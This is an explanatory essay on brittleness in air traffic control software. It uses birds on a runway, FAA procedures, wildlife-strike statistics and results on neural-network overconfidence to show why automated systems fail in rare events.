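# Why AI Systems Fail in Unusual Events: Birds on the Runway and Automated Air Traffic Control

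## How control towers handle birds, and what brittleness means

Air traffic control keeps aircraft from colliding and keeps traffic moving, both in the air and on the ground at airports. People make most of the decisions, using software that tracks aircraft, looks for conflicts and sounds alarms. Most of this software follows rules that programmers wrote, but companies are now also testing machine-learned tools, which are trained on recorded examples. Both kinds can handle ordinary traffic well for years and then fail badly when something rare happens, a weakness that engineers call brittleness. Birds are a useful case to study because controllers have written rules for this old hazard, yet the equipment in a control tower exists mainly to track aircraft.

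Suppose a tower controller has just cleared a jet for take-off, and the jet is turning onto the runway. A second jet is on final approach to the same runway, three nautical miles out. At 140 knots, a normal approach speed for an airliner, it will reach the start of the runway in about 77 seconds. Then a flock of gulls lands about halfway along the runway.

The controller's immediate task is separation, keeping aircraft a safe distance apart. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation and runs the country's air traffic system, ranks separation and safety alerts above every other duty in *Chapter 2. General Control* of its handbook for controllers. On a single runway, a departing aircraft may not start its take-off roll until an aircraft that landed before it has left the runway, or until the previous departure has crossed the far end or turned away. (If the controller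 can judge distances, a gap of 3,000 to 6,000 feet behind an airborne aircraft is enough, depending on the types of aircraft.) The FAA's *Chapter 3. Airport Traffic Control* lets a controller issue a take-off clearance before the required separation exists, given reasonable assurance that it will exist when the roll begins. The clearance therefore depends partly on a forecast of where the aircraft will be, and gulls on the runway can make that forecast wrong.

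Flow management plans routes and departure times over a longer timescale so that demand does not exceed capacity. It cannot help in the next 77 seconds, but if the gulls keep the runway out of use for twenty minutes, arrivals begin to queue in the air, and flow managers may hold other flights at their gates in distant cities.

Both jobs depend on surveillance data, which gives the positions of aircraft and vehicles and comes from radar, cameras or transponders (onboard radio units that transmit an aircraft's identity and altitude). Tower controllers also look out of the window, which matters more than surveillance data when dealing with birds.

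### From the first sighting to a clear runway

The controller has no standard instrument that reliably shows the gulls. In *Wildlife Surveillance Concept*, a study for the FAA, Hale and Koros (2016) took two controllers, two supervisors and two airline pilots through five bird scenarios to learn how towers find out about birds. Reports from pilots were the most common source. Controllers also relied on their own view from the tower and on word from airport staff, a supervisor or another controller. All of these sources have gaps. A pilot often has only one detail to give, such as an altitude, and may delay the call because flying comes first. An airport crew that telephones the tower at night may wait for an answer, since an outside call is a low priority for a controller with no supervisor on shift. A controller with binoculars may see the flock clearly but be unable to tell whether it is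 over the runway or just in front of it. The panel was small, and its controllers and supervisors came from airports with unusually many bird strikes, so their account probably overstates how often a typical tower deals with birds.

US controllers warn crews about birds that a pilot has reported, that the tower has seen, or that radar has shown and a pilot has verified. They give the birds' position, course and altitude, and their species or size if known. The FAA requires them to continue the warnings for at least 15 minutes, unless someone sees or reports that the birds are no longer a hazard. Canadian controllers need less evidence. According to Transport Canada's *Chapter 9 — Solutions — Air Traffic Service Providers*, they should also warn of possible birds when they have only an unconfirmed radar return that they believe to be a flock. ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation,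 includes provisions on reducing bird hazards in Annex 14, its standards for aerodromes, which gives airport operators much of the responsibility.

Controllers have to fit bird warnings in among their other work. Their first priority is to separate aircraft and issue safety alerts, but the FAA rule on safety alerts covers terrain, obstructions and other aircraft, and does not mention birds.

What happens to the departing jet depends on how far it has got. If birds are merely near the runway, the controller normally issues the clearance with a warning attached and the crew decides whether to go. Crews rarely ask to wait, the panel told Hale and Koros, and even then strikes remain extremely infrequent. That is worth remembering, because it means that nearly every bird warning a pilot hears precedes an uneventful take-off. Birds on the runway itself are a different matter. The controller may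 stop using the runway and call airport staff to clear it, so in the example the first jet should stay where it is, provided that it has not started to roll. If it has, the controller can still cancel the clearance, but the crew chooses whether to stop or continue. (This point comes from vZLA's *takeoff procedures*, a training page for people who simulate air traffic control as a hobby, which paraphrases the FAA rule.)

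The second jet can go around, which means breaking off the landing and climbing away for another attempt. According to vZLA's *landing procedures*, the pilot may start a go-around at any time, and the controller may order one to keep aircraft apart. If the first jet has continued its take-off while the second goes around, both are climbing away from the same runway, and the controller has to keep them apart as well as deal with the birds. The noise may also send the gulls up into the path of either aircraft.

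Airport staff, not controllers, clear birds from the runway. The FAA's *Chapter 3. Airport Traffic Control* requires a controller who learns of any condition that affects the safe use of a landing area to relay it to the airport manager. If a pilot asks to use a runway that is closed or unsafe, the controller must say so. But only the airport's management can legally close a runway, according to a note in PointSixtyFive's unofficial copy of the FAA order. Airport staff then drive out, inspect the surface and chase the birds off, while the controller keeps aircraft away from their truck. FAA guidance, reprinted in *AIM DECODED* by the flight-training site Angle of Attack, also advises pilots who see birds on or near the runway to ask for them to be dispersed before take-off. In 1996 the NTSB, the US accident investigator, urged the FAA to publish effective "scare tactic" procedures for birds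 that delay departures.

A 1993 strike at Calgary shows how this chain can fail even when everyone does their job. Transport Canada's timeline begins at 5:37 a.m., when the airport's duty manager found 200 to 300 gulls on a taxiway near the start of runway 28 and, after repeated attempts with pyrotechnics and truck horns, drove them off. The controllers put a bird warning on the 6:00 edition of the ATIS, a recorded broadcast of airport conditions that crews listen to before they call the tower. A large flock flew north at 6:25, and at 6:36 the duty manager noted gulls gathering by the taxiway again. Airliners landed on runway 28 at 6:26 and 6:37, and neither crew mentioned birds. When the controller updated the recording at 7:00, the new version no longer included the warning. A few minutes later, the crew of a Boeing 737 listened to it, and their aircraft later hit several birds. Tower controllers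 were scanning the area with binoculars but saw nothing until the impact.

The two earlier crews' silence was treated as evidence that the runway was clear, but it did not show that. They may have noticed gulls and assumed that the tower already knew, and nobody ever established whether they had. The American rule would not have forced a different choice either. It would have allowed a controller to stop issuing warnings after 15 minutes, and by 7:00 the duty manager's last recorded sighting was 24 minutes old.

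### What software does in the tower today

Automated systems now do much of the measuring and some of the alerting in air traffic control, but they make few of the decisions. Scientific American's *Can AI Replace Air Traffic Controllers?* describes digital displays of radar and position data in 2025, but also towers where controllers still tracked aircraft on paper. The table sorts the tasks that matter in the case of the gulls and the two jets.

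| Task | Who or what does it | Machine-learned? | Decides or advises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking aircraft | Radar and automatic position reports | No | Supplies data |
| Measuring runway visibility and weather | Remote sensors | No | Supplies data |
| Avoiding a collision in flight at the last moment | TCAS, a warning system on board aircraft | No | Advises the pilot |
| Watching the airfield through cameras | Aimee, on trial at Heathrow and Singapore | Yes | Advises the controller |
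| Clearances and bird warnings | Controller | – | Decides |
| Taking off despite a bird warning | Pilot | – | Decides |
| Closing the runway | Airport management | – | Decides |

Systems that only advise can still have a large effect in practice. Under FAA rules, when a crew reports that it is following a TCAS instruction to climb or descend, the controller must not contradict it and is not responsible for separating that aircraft from others until the manoeuvre is over. Some towers also have a safety logic system, software that uses surveillance of the airport surface to predict collisions and sound an alarm. It gives no orders, but when it is in full alerting mode and the weather is reasonable, the FAA allows a controller to clear one aircraft to land while another is still waiting in position on the same runway. Without the system, the controller must withhold the landing clearance until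 the waiting aircraft has begun its take-off roll or left. The system therefore allows controllers to run traffic more tightly, which makes any event that the alarm misses more dangerous.

Aimee is closest to what people usually mean by AI in a tower. Searidge Technologies, owned by the British air navigation provider NATS, built it to analyse live video and transcribed radio calls and flag possible conflicts. NATS's Andy Taylor told Scientific American that it checks, for example, whether an aircraft's tail has cleared the runway. Taylor says engineers can train the system to look for exactly what a controller looks for. That claim is hard to assess for birds, because controllers notice many things that nobody has listed.

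### Two meanings of brittleness

Missy Cummings, an engineering professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, calls an algorithm brittle when it cannot generalise or adapt to conditions outside a narrow set of assumptions. Most of her examples in *The Surprising Brittleness of AI* come from driverless cars. A car may fail to recognise a lane marking partly covered by snow, because the visible edges no longer match its internal model. A branch hanging across a traffic sign can cause the same problem. In one experiment, researchers put four black and white stickers on a stop sign, and a computer vision system classified it as a 45 mph speed limit sign.

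Her definition would fit an image classifier that learned to recognize an "occupied" runway from pictures of aircraft and trucks. Its hidden assumption is that anything blocking a runway is large and has wheels. Two hundred gulls on the runway break that assumption, so the classifier may label the runway empty. Hand-written software can be brittle in the same way if its author assumed that only aircraft and vehicles would ever need to trigger an alarm.

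David Woods, a founder of resilience engineering (the study of how people and machines together cope with surprise), uses "brittleness" to mean a system's sudden collapse at the boundary of what it can handle. Cummings examines an algorithm and its assumptions, while Woods's system can be a whole tower, including its staff and procedures. His definition also requires the failure to be sudden. Software that slowly got worse as conditions became stranger, giving people time to step in, could be brittle by her definition but not by his.

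An algorithm can be brittle without making the whole tower brittle, as when the classifier misses the gulls but the controller sees them and sends the second jet around. No algorithm was involved at Calgary. The arrangement of patrols, radio calls and recorded warnings coped with gulls for well over an hour, then failed all at once when the reports stopped, which is much nearer to Woods's meaning. A working definition can combine both meanings by treating brittleness as a sharp loss of performance when conditions leave the range a system was built or trained for. Anyone using this definition has to specify whether the system is the software or the tower around it.

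### Rare, unseen and unforeseen events

Unusual events cause systems to fail for different reasons. Some are known but rare, and people have described them and written procedures for them but have few examples. Others are missing from the system's inputs because no sensor or data feed picks them up. The rest are unforeseen, meaning nobody who designed or operated the system had thought of them.

A flock on a runway is a known hazard. An old circular from the Federal Aviation Agency, as the FAA was called until 1967, already provided for possible closure when flocks roost on runways. The US Air Force runs a bird-hazard service whose "severe" code covers bird activity on or immediately above the active runway, according to CFI Notebook's *Bird Hazards*, a page for student pilots. The controllers and supervisors who spoke to Hale and Koros reported that birds affected operations anywhere from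 several times a week to 30 times a day. One of the pilots remembered about 250 strikes and close calls in a 30-year career, while the other remembered three in 50 years. Birds are common near at least some airports, but the exact combination in the example must be much rarer, with a flock on the runway, one aircraft about to take off and another a little over a minute from landing.

Much of the software in use also receives no data about the flock. Air traffic radar is designed to detect targets that are large, fast and high, and that usually carry a transponder. Gulls have none of these features, and Hale and Koros explain that the terminal radar system filters birds out, so they appear on controllers' screens rarely and only in flickers. A program that manages runway separation from surveillance data alone would receive the same picture with or without the gulls, showing two properly spaced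 aircraft with nothing between them. Its answer would be correct for that picture. More training on the same pictures would not teach it to tell the two situations apart, because the picture does not change when the birds land.

The label depends on both the event and the system, and it can change. A controller may be able to see a flock by day but not at night. If an airport installs a dedicated bird radar and connects it to the tower, the gulls move from "absent" to "known but rare". That is progress, but the software still has to respond sensibly to a signal it rarely receives.

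The rule book has covered flocks landing on runways for decades. Designers who build a runway system that takes no account of birds have left out a documented hazard, and the resulting failures are foreseeable. Birds could still play a part in an unforeseen event, most likely through a combination of failures that nobody had considered.

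## Why routine records say little about rare events

To build runway software that can handle gulls, developers need past examples to train and test it on. Air traffic systems mostly store routine data, which are records of ordinary operations that include few or no rare events. American records of birds hitting aircraft are kept separately in the National Wildlife Strike Database, which the FAA runs with the US Department of Agriculture.

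The FAA's *Frequently Asked Questions and Answers* gives the latest count, about 24,500 strikes at 870 US airports in 2025. The FAA's *Wildlife Strikes to Civil Aircraft in the United States, 1990–2024* (2025) gives more detail for earlier years. The table combines both sources and counts each take-off or landing as one movement.

| Measure | Figure | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Reported strikes | About 24,500 | US airports, 2025 |
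| Share causing damage | 4% (823 of 22,372) | All reports, 2024 |
| Share involving more than one animal | 11% (35,238 of 319,047) | All reports, 1990–2024 |
| Strikes per 10,000 movements | 4.1 | Commercial aircraft at 338 larger airports, 2024 |
| Damaging strikes per 10,000 movements | 0.15 | Commercial aircraft at 338 larger airports, 2024 |

Birds accounted for 94% of the 2024 wildlife strikes in the United States, and bats, land mammals and reptiles made up the rest. How often an aircraft hits several animals at once depends heavily on the species. It happened in 18% of gull strikes and 32% of strikes with ducks, geese and swans, but in only 4% of strikes with birds of prey.

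### Common in a country, rare on a runway

If the 11% share held in 2024, aircraft hit groups of animals roughly 2,500 times that year, or nearly seven times a day. The 809 US airports that had strikes would then have averaged about three of these each for the year. An average airport therefore has less than a 1% chance of such a strike on any given day, and a single runway at a large airport has an even smaller chance.

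Real airports can differ greatly from this average. Denver had at least 863 wildlife strikes in 2025, according to KUNC's *DIA air traffic is hitting more wildlife than usual* (2026). Bird strikes also vary by season, and 54% of those in the US happen between July and October. A developer who recorded a quiet runway from January to April might capture no flocks.

Birds are also near runways far more often than aircraft hit them. Federal wildlife agents at Denver drove off more than 126,000 birds in 2025, about 146 for every strike. The total comes from a wildlife report that KUNC obtained through an open records request. Many of those birds would have made useful training examples, but a developer can't tell from a yearly total which birds were on a runway, or when.

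The most dangerous strikes are a tiny part of the record. Between 1990 and 2024 the FAA logged 305,813 bird strikes. Of these, 26,327 hit at least one engine, 5,522 damaged an engine and 182 damaged more than one, which is 0.06% of the total, or about five a year. In December 2024 a Boeing 737 approaching Muan in South Korea took ducks into both engines, and the crash that followed killed 179 of the 181 people on board. If a model were trained on typical bird strikes, most of its examples would involve single birds that did no damage.

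### How an average hides the failure

Suppose a flock is on the runway in 1 of every 10,000 movements. This rate is illustrative but plausible, since the FAA's numbers imply about one strike with several animals per 22,000 commercial movements, and flocks must be present more often than aircraft hit them. A system that handles every ordinary movement correctly but fails whenever a flock is present would score 99.99%. On a runway with 900 movements a day, it would fail about once every 11 days.

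The average can even rank the worse system first. Suppose a rival handles every flock but needlessly asks the controller to check an empty runway in 2 of every 10,000 movements. It scores 99.98% and ranks second. A buyer who asked for the score on flocks alone would see 0% for the top-ranked system and 100% for the rival.

Training has the same problem. Developers commonly train a model by adjusting it to reduce its average error over all the examples. If *p* is the share of examples that contain a flock, then:

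average error = (1 − *p*) × error on ordinary movements + *p* × error on flocks

Let *p* be 0.0001, the error on ordinary movements 0.01 and the error on flocks 5, which is 500 times larger. The average error is then about 0.0105, and flocks contribute only 0.0005 of it, or less than 5%. Reducing the error on ordinary movements by a twentieth would improve the average as much as eliminating the error on flocks. Models are also usually trained on small batches of examples. With 256 movements in a batch, only about one batch in 40 would contain a flock, and the rest would adjust the model for ordinary traffic alone.

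Although bird flocks carry little weight in training, they account for most of the remaining error once a large model handles ordinary traffic almost perfectly, and further training will reduce that error. But the model may do this by memorising the few flocks in its records, which helps little when the next flock looks different.

### What a clean record can prove

A long run without failures is evidence that a system is safe, and statisticians have a simple formula, the rule of three, for how much evidence. Let *p* now be the probability of failure in each trial and *n* the number of independent trials. The chance of seeing no failures at all is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set that chance to 5%:

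(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. A system with a higher failure rate than this would have had less than a 5% chance of producing the clean record. So 3/*n* is a 95% upper bound on the failure rate rather than an estimate of it, and the true rate may be much lower.

Suppose a regulator wants evidence that a system fails in fewer than 1 in 10 million movements. For the bound to fall that low, *n* must be 30 million. At 900 movements a day, that takes about 91 years without a failure. If one failure occurs, the requirement rises to about 47 million movements, or 144 years.

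Short trials reveal very little about how a system handles rare events. If flocks appear in 1 of 10,000 movements, a system that fails at every flock still has a 37% chance of completing an 11-day trial without a failure, because no flock appears. Even a month without a failure, or about 27,000 movements, does not quite rule out such a system at the 95% level.

The strike database lists 257 strikes on white-tailed jackrabbits from 1990 to 2024, and none of the reports recorded damage. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the rate of damaging strikes is 3/257, or about 1 in 86. In April 2025, KUNC reports, an engine of a United Boeing 737 taking off from Denver ingested a jackrabbit. The aircraft made an emergency landing, and the damage cost $344,500. Jackrabbits can therefore damage aircraft, which the bound had allowed for. The bound was probably too low, because 55% of reports on land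 mammals don't state whether there was damage. If that share holds for jackrabbits, only about 116 of the 257 reports rule out damage, and the bound is nearer 1 in 39.

The rule also depends on several assumptions, most of which are doubtful on a runway. The trials have to be independent, but a flock that stays for twenty minutes affects many movements in a row, so 30 million movements amount to far fewer than 30 million independent trials. Someone has to notice every failure. The system also has to stay the same, so a software update that changes its behaviour weakens the case for counting earlier movements.

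Conditions must also stay the same for 91 years, which is unlikely. The FAA describes large changes within a much shorter period. The North American osprey population roughly doubled between 1990 and 2023, and the number of black vultures rose fivefold. The share of US turbine-powered transport aircraft with three or four engines fell from 94% in 1965 to 3% in 2022. Newer engines are also quieter, which makes it harder for birds to detect an approaching jet. A clean record from the 1990s would therefore reflect a different mix of birds and aircraft from today's.

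### Events that the records leave out

A record can include a rare event without identifying it. If the second jet in the example goes around because of the gulls, its surveillance track shows only a descent followed by a climb. A truck on the runway or a sudden change in the wind can produce the same track. A model trained on tracks alone could learn how often go-arounds happen and what they look like, but it could not learn that birds caused some of them. To identify the cause, someone would have to match each track to a radio call or a pilot's report, if one exists.

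The strike database cannot fill this gap because it mostly lists collisions, and a crew that goes around in time has no strike to report. When a strike leads to a go-around, the FAA counts it under "other" effects, along with smoke in the cabin and evasive manoeuvres. Rejected take-offs have their own category, with 3,199 cases in 35 years, including some in which the pilot only saw an animal on the runway. However, 1,475 of these reports do not give the aircraft's speed.

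Many strike reports cannot be linked to a flight. In 2024, 30% of strike reports came from airport staff who found fresh remains on or near the airport after a strike that nobody had seen or reported. These reports are good evidence that an animal was there, but they do not identify the aircraft that hit it. Across the whole database, 44% of reports omit the time of day.

Other strikes never reach the database. Reporting is voluntary, according to the FAA's *No Fowl Play*, although since 2012 FAA air traffic staff have had to report every bird strike they learn of. The FAA estimates that reports covered about 20% of strikes on commercial aircraft in the 1990s. For 2009–2013, it estimates that reports covered 91% of such strikes at airports certified for passenger service, but only 47% at those airports when private aircraft are included.

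Better reporting can look like growing danger. At the larger airports, reported strikes rose from 1.3 per 10,000 commercial movements in 2000 to 4.1 in 2024, while the rate of damaging strikes barely changed, from 0.140 to 0.146. Over the same period, the average weight of the birds in the reports fell from 0.76 kg to 0.27 kg. The FAA attributes this to better reporting of strikes on small birds, which rarely cause damage. A model trained on the raw counts would estimate that the hazard had tripled.

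Near misses are even harder to count, since an aircraft that passes just above a flock leaves no remains. The two crews who landed at Calgary shortly before the 1993 strike didn't mention birds, so a training set built from their reports would probably label both landings "no birds". Those labels may be wrong, and training on a wrong label is worse than having no label. If half of all cases with a flock present are labeled "no birds", a model that outputs probabilities will learn to give only a 50% chance of a flock, even when its sensors clearly show one.

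### More data, heavier weights and invented examples

One remedy is to collect more data. With flocks in 1 of 10,000 movements, a developer who wants 1,000 cases needs 10 million movements, or about 30 years on the runway in the example. The 338 larger US airports handled 22.5 million commercial movements in 2024, so together they could supply the cases in under six months. This would help a great deal if sensors at those airports could detect the birds and somebody labelled the flocks. It also assumes that flocks elsewhere resemble the local ones, which is doubtful because aircraft in the FAA's records have hit 656 species of bird, and data on pigeons at Denver may be a poor guide to gulls on a coastal runway.

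Pooling data from all 338 airports would also cut the 91-year test to about 16 months. But the same system would have to be running at every airport before anyone had the evidence that it was safe, and the overall failure rate could hide a much worse rate at a few airports.

Reweighting keeps the same records but makes rare ones count for more in training. If a developer gives each flock example a weight of 9,999, flocks and ordinary movements contribute equally to the average. This addresses the low weight described above, but it assumes that someone has labelled the flocks correctly and that they resemble future ones. It adds no new examples, so the model still has only ten flocks to learn from, and a record wrongly labelled as a flock now has as much influence as 9,999 ordinary records. Reweighting can't help with an event that is missing from the records, because there is no example to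 weight.

Reweighting can also cause false alarms, since the model trains as if half of all movements involved a flock. Suppose it catches 99% of flocks but also raises an alarm in 1% of ordinary movements. In 10,000 movements, it would produce about one correct alarm and 100 false ones. The developer can correct for the true frequency afterwards, usually by requiring stronger evidence before the system raises an alarm, but it will then miss more flocks.

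Synthetic examples are artificial records, such as camera images with gulls added by software. They can show thousands of flocks in different light, weather and positions, including combinations that no airport has recorded. The developer has to decide what those flocks look like and how they behave. If every simulated gull sits still until the aircraft has passed, the model will not be trained on birds that take off at the noise. Synthetic data therefore works best for rare events that developers already know about, because an event that nobody has thought of will not be in the simulation.

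Developers can check for such mistakes by training on synthetic flocks and testing on real ones held back from training, but real flocks are still scarce. If a system handles 30 real flocks without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate is 10%. Lowering that bound to 1% takes 300 flocks without a failure, or about nine years of traffic on the example runway at one flock per 10,000 movements. A single recorded failure can help engineers find a fault, but it isn't enough to establish how often the system fails.

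## What a trained model does in a situation it has not met

More training examples of flocks help a model only if its input contains some trace of the birds. A program that receives only aircraft positions and flight plans gets the same input with or without the gulls. Most trained models are deterministic unless their designers add randomness, so the same input always produces the same output. If such a program has to recommend either clearing the first jet for take-off or holding it, its recommendation will be the same whether or not the gulls are there.

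The sensors and data feeds are a function *g* that turns a situation into an input, and the model is a function *f* that turns that input into a recommendation. If *g*(empty runway) = *g*(runway with gulls), then *f*(*g*(empty runway)) = *f*(*g*(runway with gulls)). This is true for every *f*, so a larger model or longer training makes no difference. To get different recommendations, developers have to change *g*, for example by adding a camera or a bird radar.

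Flocks are so rare that always clearing the jet scores far better on average than always holding it, so training will push the program towards clearing. Holding half of all take-offs at random would prevent half of the take-offs into flocks, but it would also delay half of the ordinary traffic.

Other inputs can provide hints. If flocks were ten times as common on summer mornings, a program that received the date and time could learn this, but 999 of every 1,000 summer-morning holds would still be unnecessary. Aircraft positions also change once somebody reacts to the birds. If the second jet goes around, its track shows a climb, but by then a pilot or controller has already noticed the problem the software was supposed to catch.

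The same gap exists in software that is already in use. *Unlocking air traffic flow prediction through microscopic aircraft-state modeling* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes AeroSense, a machine-learned system that forecasts how many aircraft will pass through the airspace around an international airport in the next 15 minutes. It runs on live data and advises staff, who make all the decisions. For each aircraft, it receives 18 numbers covering position, motion, two autopilot settings, the aircraft's relation to the airspace boundaries and the time of day. None of them describes birds, the weather or the runway surface.

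Leaving these out probably makes AeroSense only slightly less accurate on an average day. In the main test, its forecasts were off by an average of 1.3 aircraft in the lower part of the airspace and 1.4 in the upper part, or about 11% and 4% of the traffic. That may be good enough for flow management. But a low average error gives developers little reason to add an input that matters only a few times a year.

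### When the birds are visible but unfamiliar

Now suppose the airport installs a camera, so the software receives different input in the two situations. The images go to the classifier imagined earlier, which learned the labels "clear" and "occupied" from pictures of aircraft and trucks. Images of the gulls are unfamiliar inputs, meaning inputs unlike the training data.

The classifier has to extrapolate, which means producing an output for a case outside the range of its examples. Training adjusts a model until its outputs fit the examples, but many different models can fit the same ones. Suppose the inputs 1, 2 and 3 have the outcomes 1, 2 and 3. The formula *y* = *x* fits these examples perfectly, and so does *y* = *x* + (*x* − 1)(*x* − 2)(*x* − 3). For an input of 6, the first formula gives 6 and the second gives 66. The examples don't show which formula is right, so the model's output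 depends on the kind of formula the designer chose and on how training happened to proceed. An image contains thousands or millions of numbers instead of one, so there are far more ways for models to give the same outputs for the training pictures and different ones for pictures of gulls.

A model may also rely on a cue that worked only in training. The classifier could have learned in this way to identify obstacles by their large size and wheels. A detector of large objects with wheels would score as well on the training pictures as a detector of anything that blocks the runway. The difference appears only when something without those features lands on the runway.

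A US Air Force test may be an example of this. According to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, Major General Daniel Simpson described an experimental missile-recognition program that performed well under ideal conditions. Its first data came from a sensor looking for a single missile at a slanting angle. When testers gave it data from a different sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above, it was right about 25% of the time, although its confidence was 90%. Simpson blamed the training data. His account doesn't include the number of images, and because the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, it doesn't show which change caused the failure.

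The classifier in the example has a further problem, because "clear" and "occupied" are its only possible answers. For each image it computes a score for each label, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into percentages that add up to 100%. If *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the two scores, then:

confidence in label 1 = exp(*s*₁) / (exp(*s*₁) + exp(*s*₂))

With more labels, the bottom of the fraction has one term for each. The table applies the formula to three pairs of scores.

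| Score for "clear" | Score for "occupied" | Confidence in "clear" |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 73% |
| 10 | 5 | 99.3% |
| −8 | −9 | 73% |

In the first row, exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(1) about 2.72, so the confidence is 7.39 divided by their sum, or about 73%. The second row multiplies both scores by five, which keeps the labels in the same order but raises the confidence to 99.3%. The third row subtracts ten from each of the original scores. The confidence is still 73%, because softmax depends only on the difference between the scores. A picture of gulls can therefore score very low on both labels, which might mean it resembles neither, and still produce a confident "clear".

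### Confidence far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that the confidence of a common type of neural network can rise as its inputs become stranger. These networks are made of ReLUs, or rectified linear units, which replace negative numbers with zero and leave positive numbers unchanged. Such a network divides all possible inputs into a finite number of regions. Within each region, every label's score is a linear function of the input, so it changes at a constant rate along any straight line.

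The proof takes an input *x* and multiplies it by a larger and larger number *t*. Beyond some value of *t*, the scaled input remains in the same region forever. The score for label *k* is then:

*s*ₖ = *t* × (*v*ₖ · *x*) + *a*ₖ

Here *v*ₖ and *a*ₖ are fixed weights for that region, and *v*ₖ · *x* is the sum of each part of the input multiplied by its weight. As *t* grows, the gap between the highest score and the others widens, and the confidence that softmax assigns to the highest score approaches 100%.

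Suppose the score for "clear" minus the score for "occupied" is 0.1*t* − 0.5. At *t* = 1 the network outputs "occupied" with 60% confidence. At *t* = 10 it outputs "clear" with 62% confidence, which rises to 98.9% at *t* = 50 and 99.99% at *t* = 100. Its confidence in "clear" rises as the input moves further from the training data, even though there is no new evidence about the runway.

The theorem applies only when the network's scores are made up of linear pieces in this way, which is true of many standard image networks. It also requires that no two labels have identical weights within a region, and Hein and colleagues consider identical weights very unlikely in a normally trained network. The result covers almost every direction in which an input can grow, but it assumes the input can grow without limit. Pixels have a maximum brightness, so the theorem does not directly apply to camera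 images. A picture of a flock of gulls is also not an ordinary runway picture multiplied by a large number, so the theorem does not show what a particular classifier will do with gulls. It does show that a ReLU network will not automatically become less confident as inputs get stranger.

Designers can prevent this overconfidence by changing the network, but not by adjusting its percentages afterwards. Dividing all the scores by a constant, a common way to reduce overconfidence, only delays the rise in confidence, because the scores keep growing. Hein and colleagues show that a network that bases its scores on the distance to stored examples gives nearly equal confidence to all labels when an input is far from every example. A later paper, *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023), proves that adding a suitable extra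 label can also prevent the overconfidence. Other methods try to flag unfamiliar inputs before anyone acts on the label.

There is also evidence that networks often behave more cautiously in practice. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) reports that, as inputs move away from the training data, predictions often drift towards a constant value, which is often close to the best guess the network could make without any input. The paper also cites earlier work in which softmax confidence tended to be lower on unfamiliar inputs. This tendency is consistent with the theorem, which concerns inputs that grow without limit.

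For a runway, however, a predictable default can be just as dangerous as an erratic one, depending on how the developer balanced the training data. If flocks appear in 1 of 10,000 training images, the best guess without looking is a 0.01% chance of a flock. A network that returned to this default for a strange image would report a clear runway with 99.99% confidence. If the developer had reweighted the examples so that flocks and ordinary movements counted equally, the default would be closer to 50%, which is a much better reason to ask the controller to look.

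### Noisy data and new situations

Developers often call a model robust after testing it on corrupted inputs. Those tests are useful, but they differ from tests on new situations. Noise makes the measurements less accurate but doesn't change the correct answer. If radar places the second jet 50 metres to one side of its true position, the jet is still landing on the same runway. If gulls close that runway, the reported positions may be perfect, but the jet will no longer land there.

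Wang and colleagues tested AeroSense on the two common kinds of corruption in surveillance data, missing aircraft and random errors. They removed up to 30% of the aircraft at random from the inputs of 22,490 test cases. This was a severe test, since only 0.0381% of observations were missing from the original records. In a separate test, they added random errors to 8 of the 18 inputs, with a standard deviation of up to 20% of each input's normal spread in the training data. AeroSense's forecasts got worse gradually and stayed more accurate than those of two rival models that received the same aircraft data.

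These results suggest that AeroSense can cope with imperfect surveillance. They provide little evidence about how it would handle a closed runway, because in every test case the aircraft went on to do what they had done in the original record. The noise test also preserved the number and mix of aircraft. Wang and colleagues call these controlled stress tests and do not claim to reproduce real surveillance failures.

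Suppose the gulls now close the runway. Departures stay on the ground and some arrivals wait outside the region, so the number of aircraft over the next 15 minutes may differ from any that followed the same positions in the training data. AeroSense would receive no sign of the closure until the aircraft began to move differently. Its first few forecasts are therefore likely to be wrong, and staff would need those forecasts to decide which flights to hold. Forecasts made a few minutes later might be accurate again, since the system uses the latest positions and can update every minute.

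The study also contains two tests of distribution shift, a difference between the situations a model was trained on and those it is used in. In one, Wang and colleagues held back each month from June to October 2025 in turn and trained on the other four. The average error was 1.66 aircraft in the lower airspace and 1.73 in the upper, compared with 1.31 and 1.45 in the main test. Part of the increase may come from training on fewer months rather than from the change of season.

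The other test used live data from 4 June 2026, seven months after the training records ended. AeroSense made 1,440 forecasts that day without retraining, with average errors of 1.20 and 1.46 aircraft. Its accuracy held up well, but a single day is far too short to test rare events. Its warnings of unusually heavy traffic were less reliable than the averages suggest, catching 65% of the busy periods in the lower airspace and 79% in the upper.

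### What broad knowledge can add

Developers train large language models on text that includes accident reports, bird guides and probably the FAA's handbook for controllers. Vision-language models also accept images. They have an advantage over a classifier trained only on runway pictures because they can produce the words "birds on the runway" even if no developer has provided a "flock" label. If a pilot reports gulls, the model may also generate a sensible response, since its training text describes what controllers do about them. That text may contain many accounts of events that are rare in one airport's records.

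A language model that receives only aircraft positions has no more information about the gulls than any other program given the same input. It can't infer from general knowledge of birds that some have just landed, so that knowledge can help only if a camera, a radar or a person has already put the birds into the input.

The closest test on emergencies concerns pilots rather than controllers. *AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 language models on 73 tasks based on the emergency procedures of two aircraft types. The models had to carry out the procedures in a simulated cockpit while obeying safety limits. The best model had a success rate of 72.6%. In most of the failed runs, the model reached all the critical goals but left other required ones unfinished. Models also skipped steps that they had completed in other runs of the same task. The best model's result is respectable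 for a general-purpose system on a demanding test, but an aircraft handbook already covers these emergencies. They are known but rare, so the results are weak evidence of how models would handle unforeseen events.

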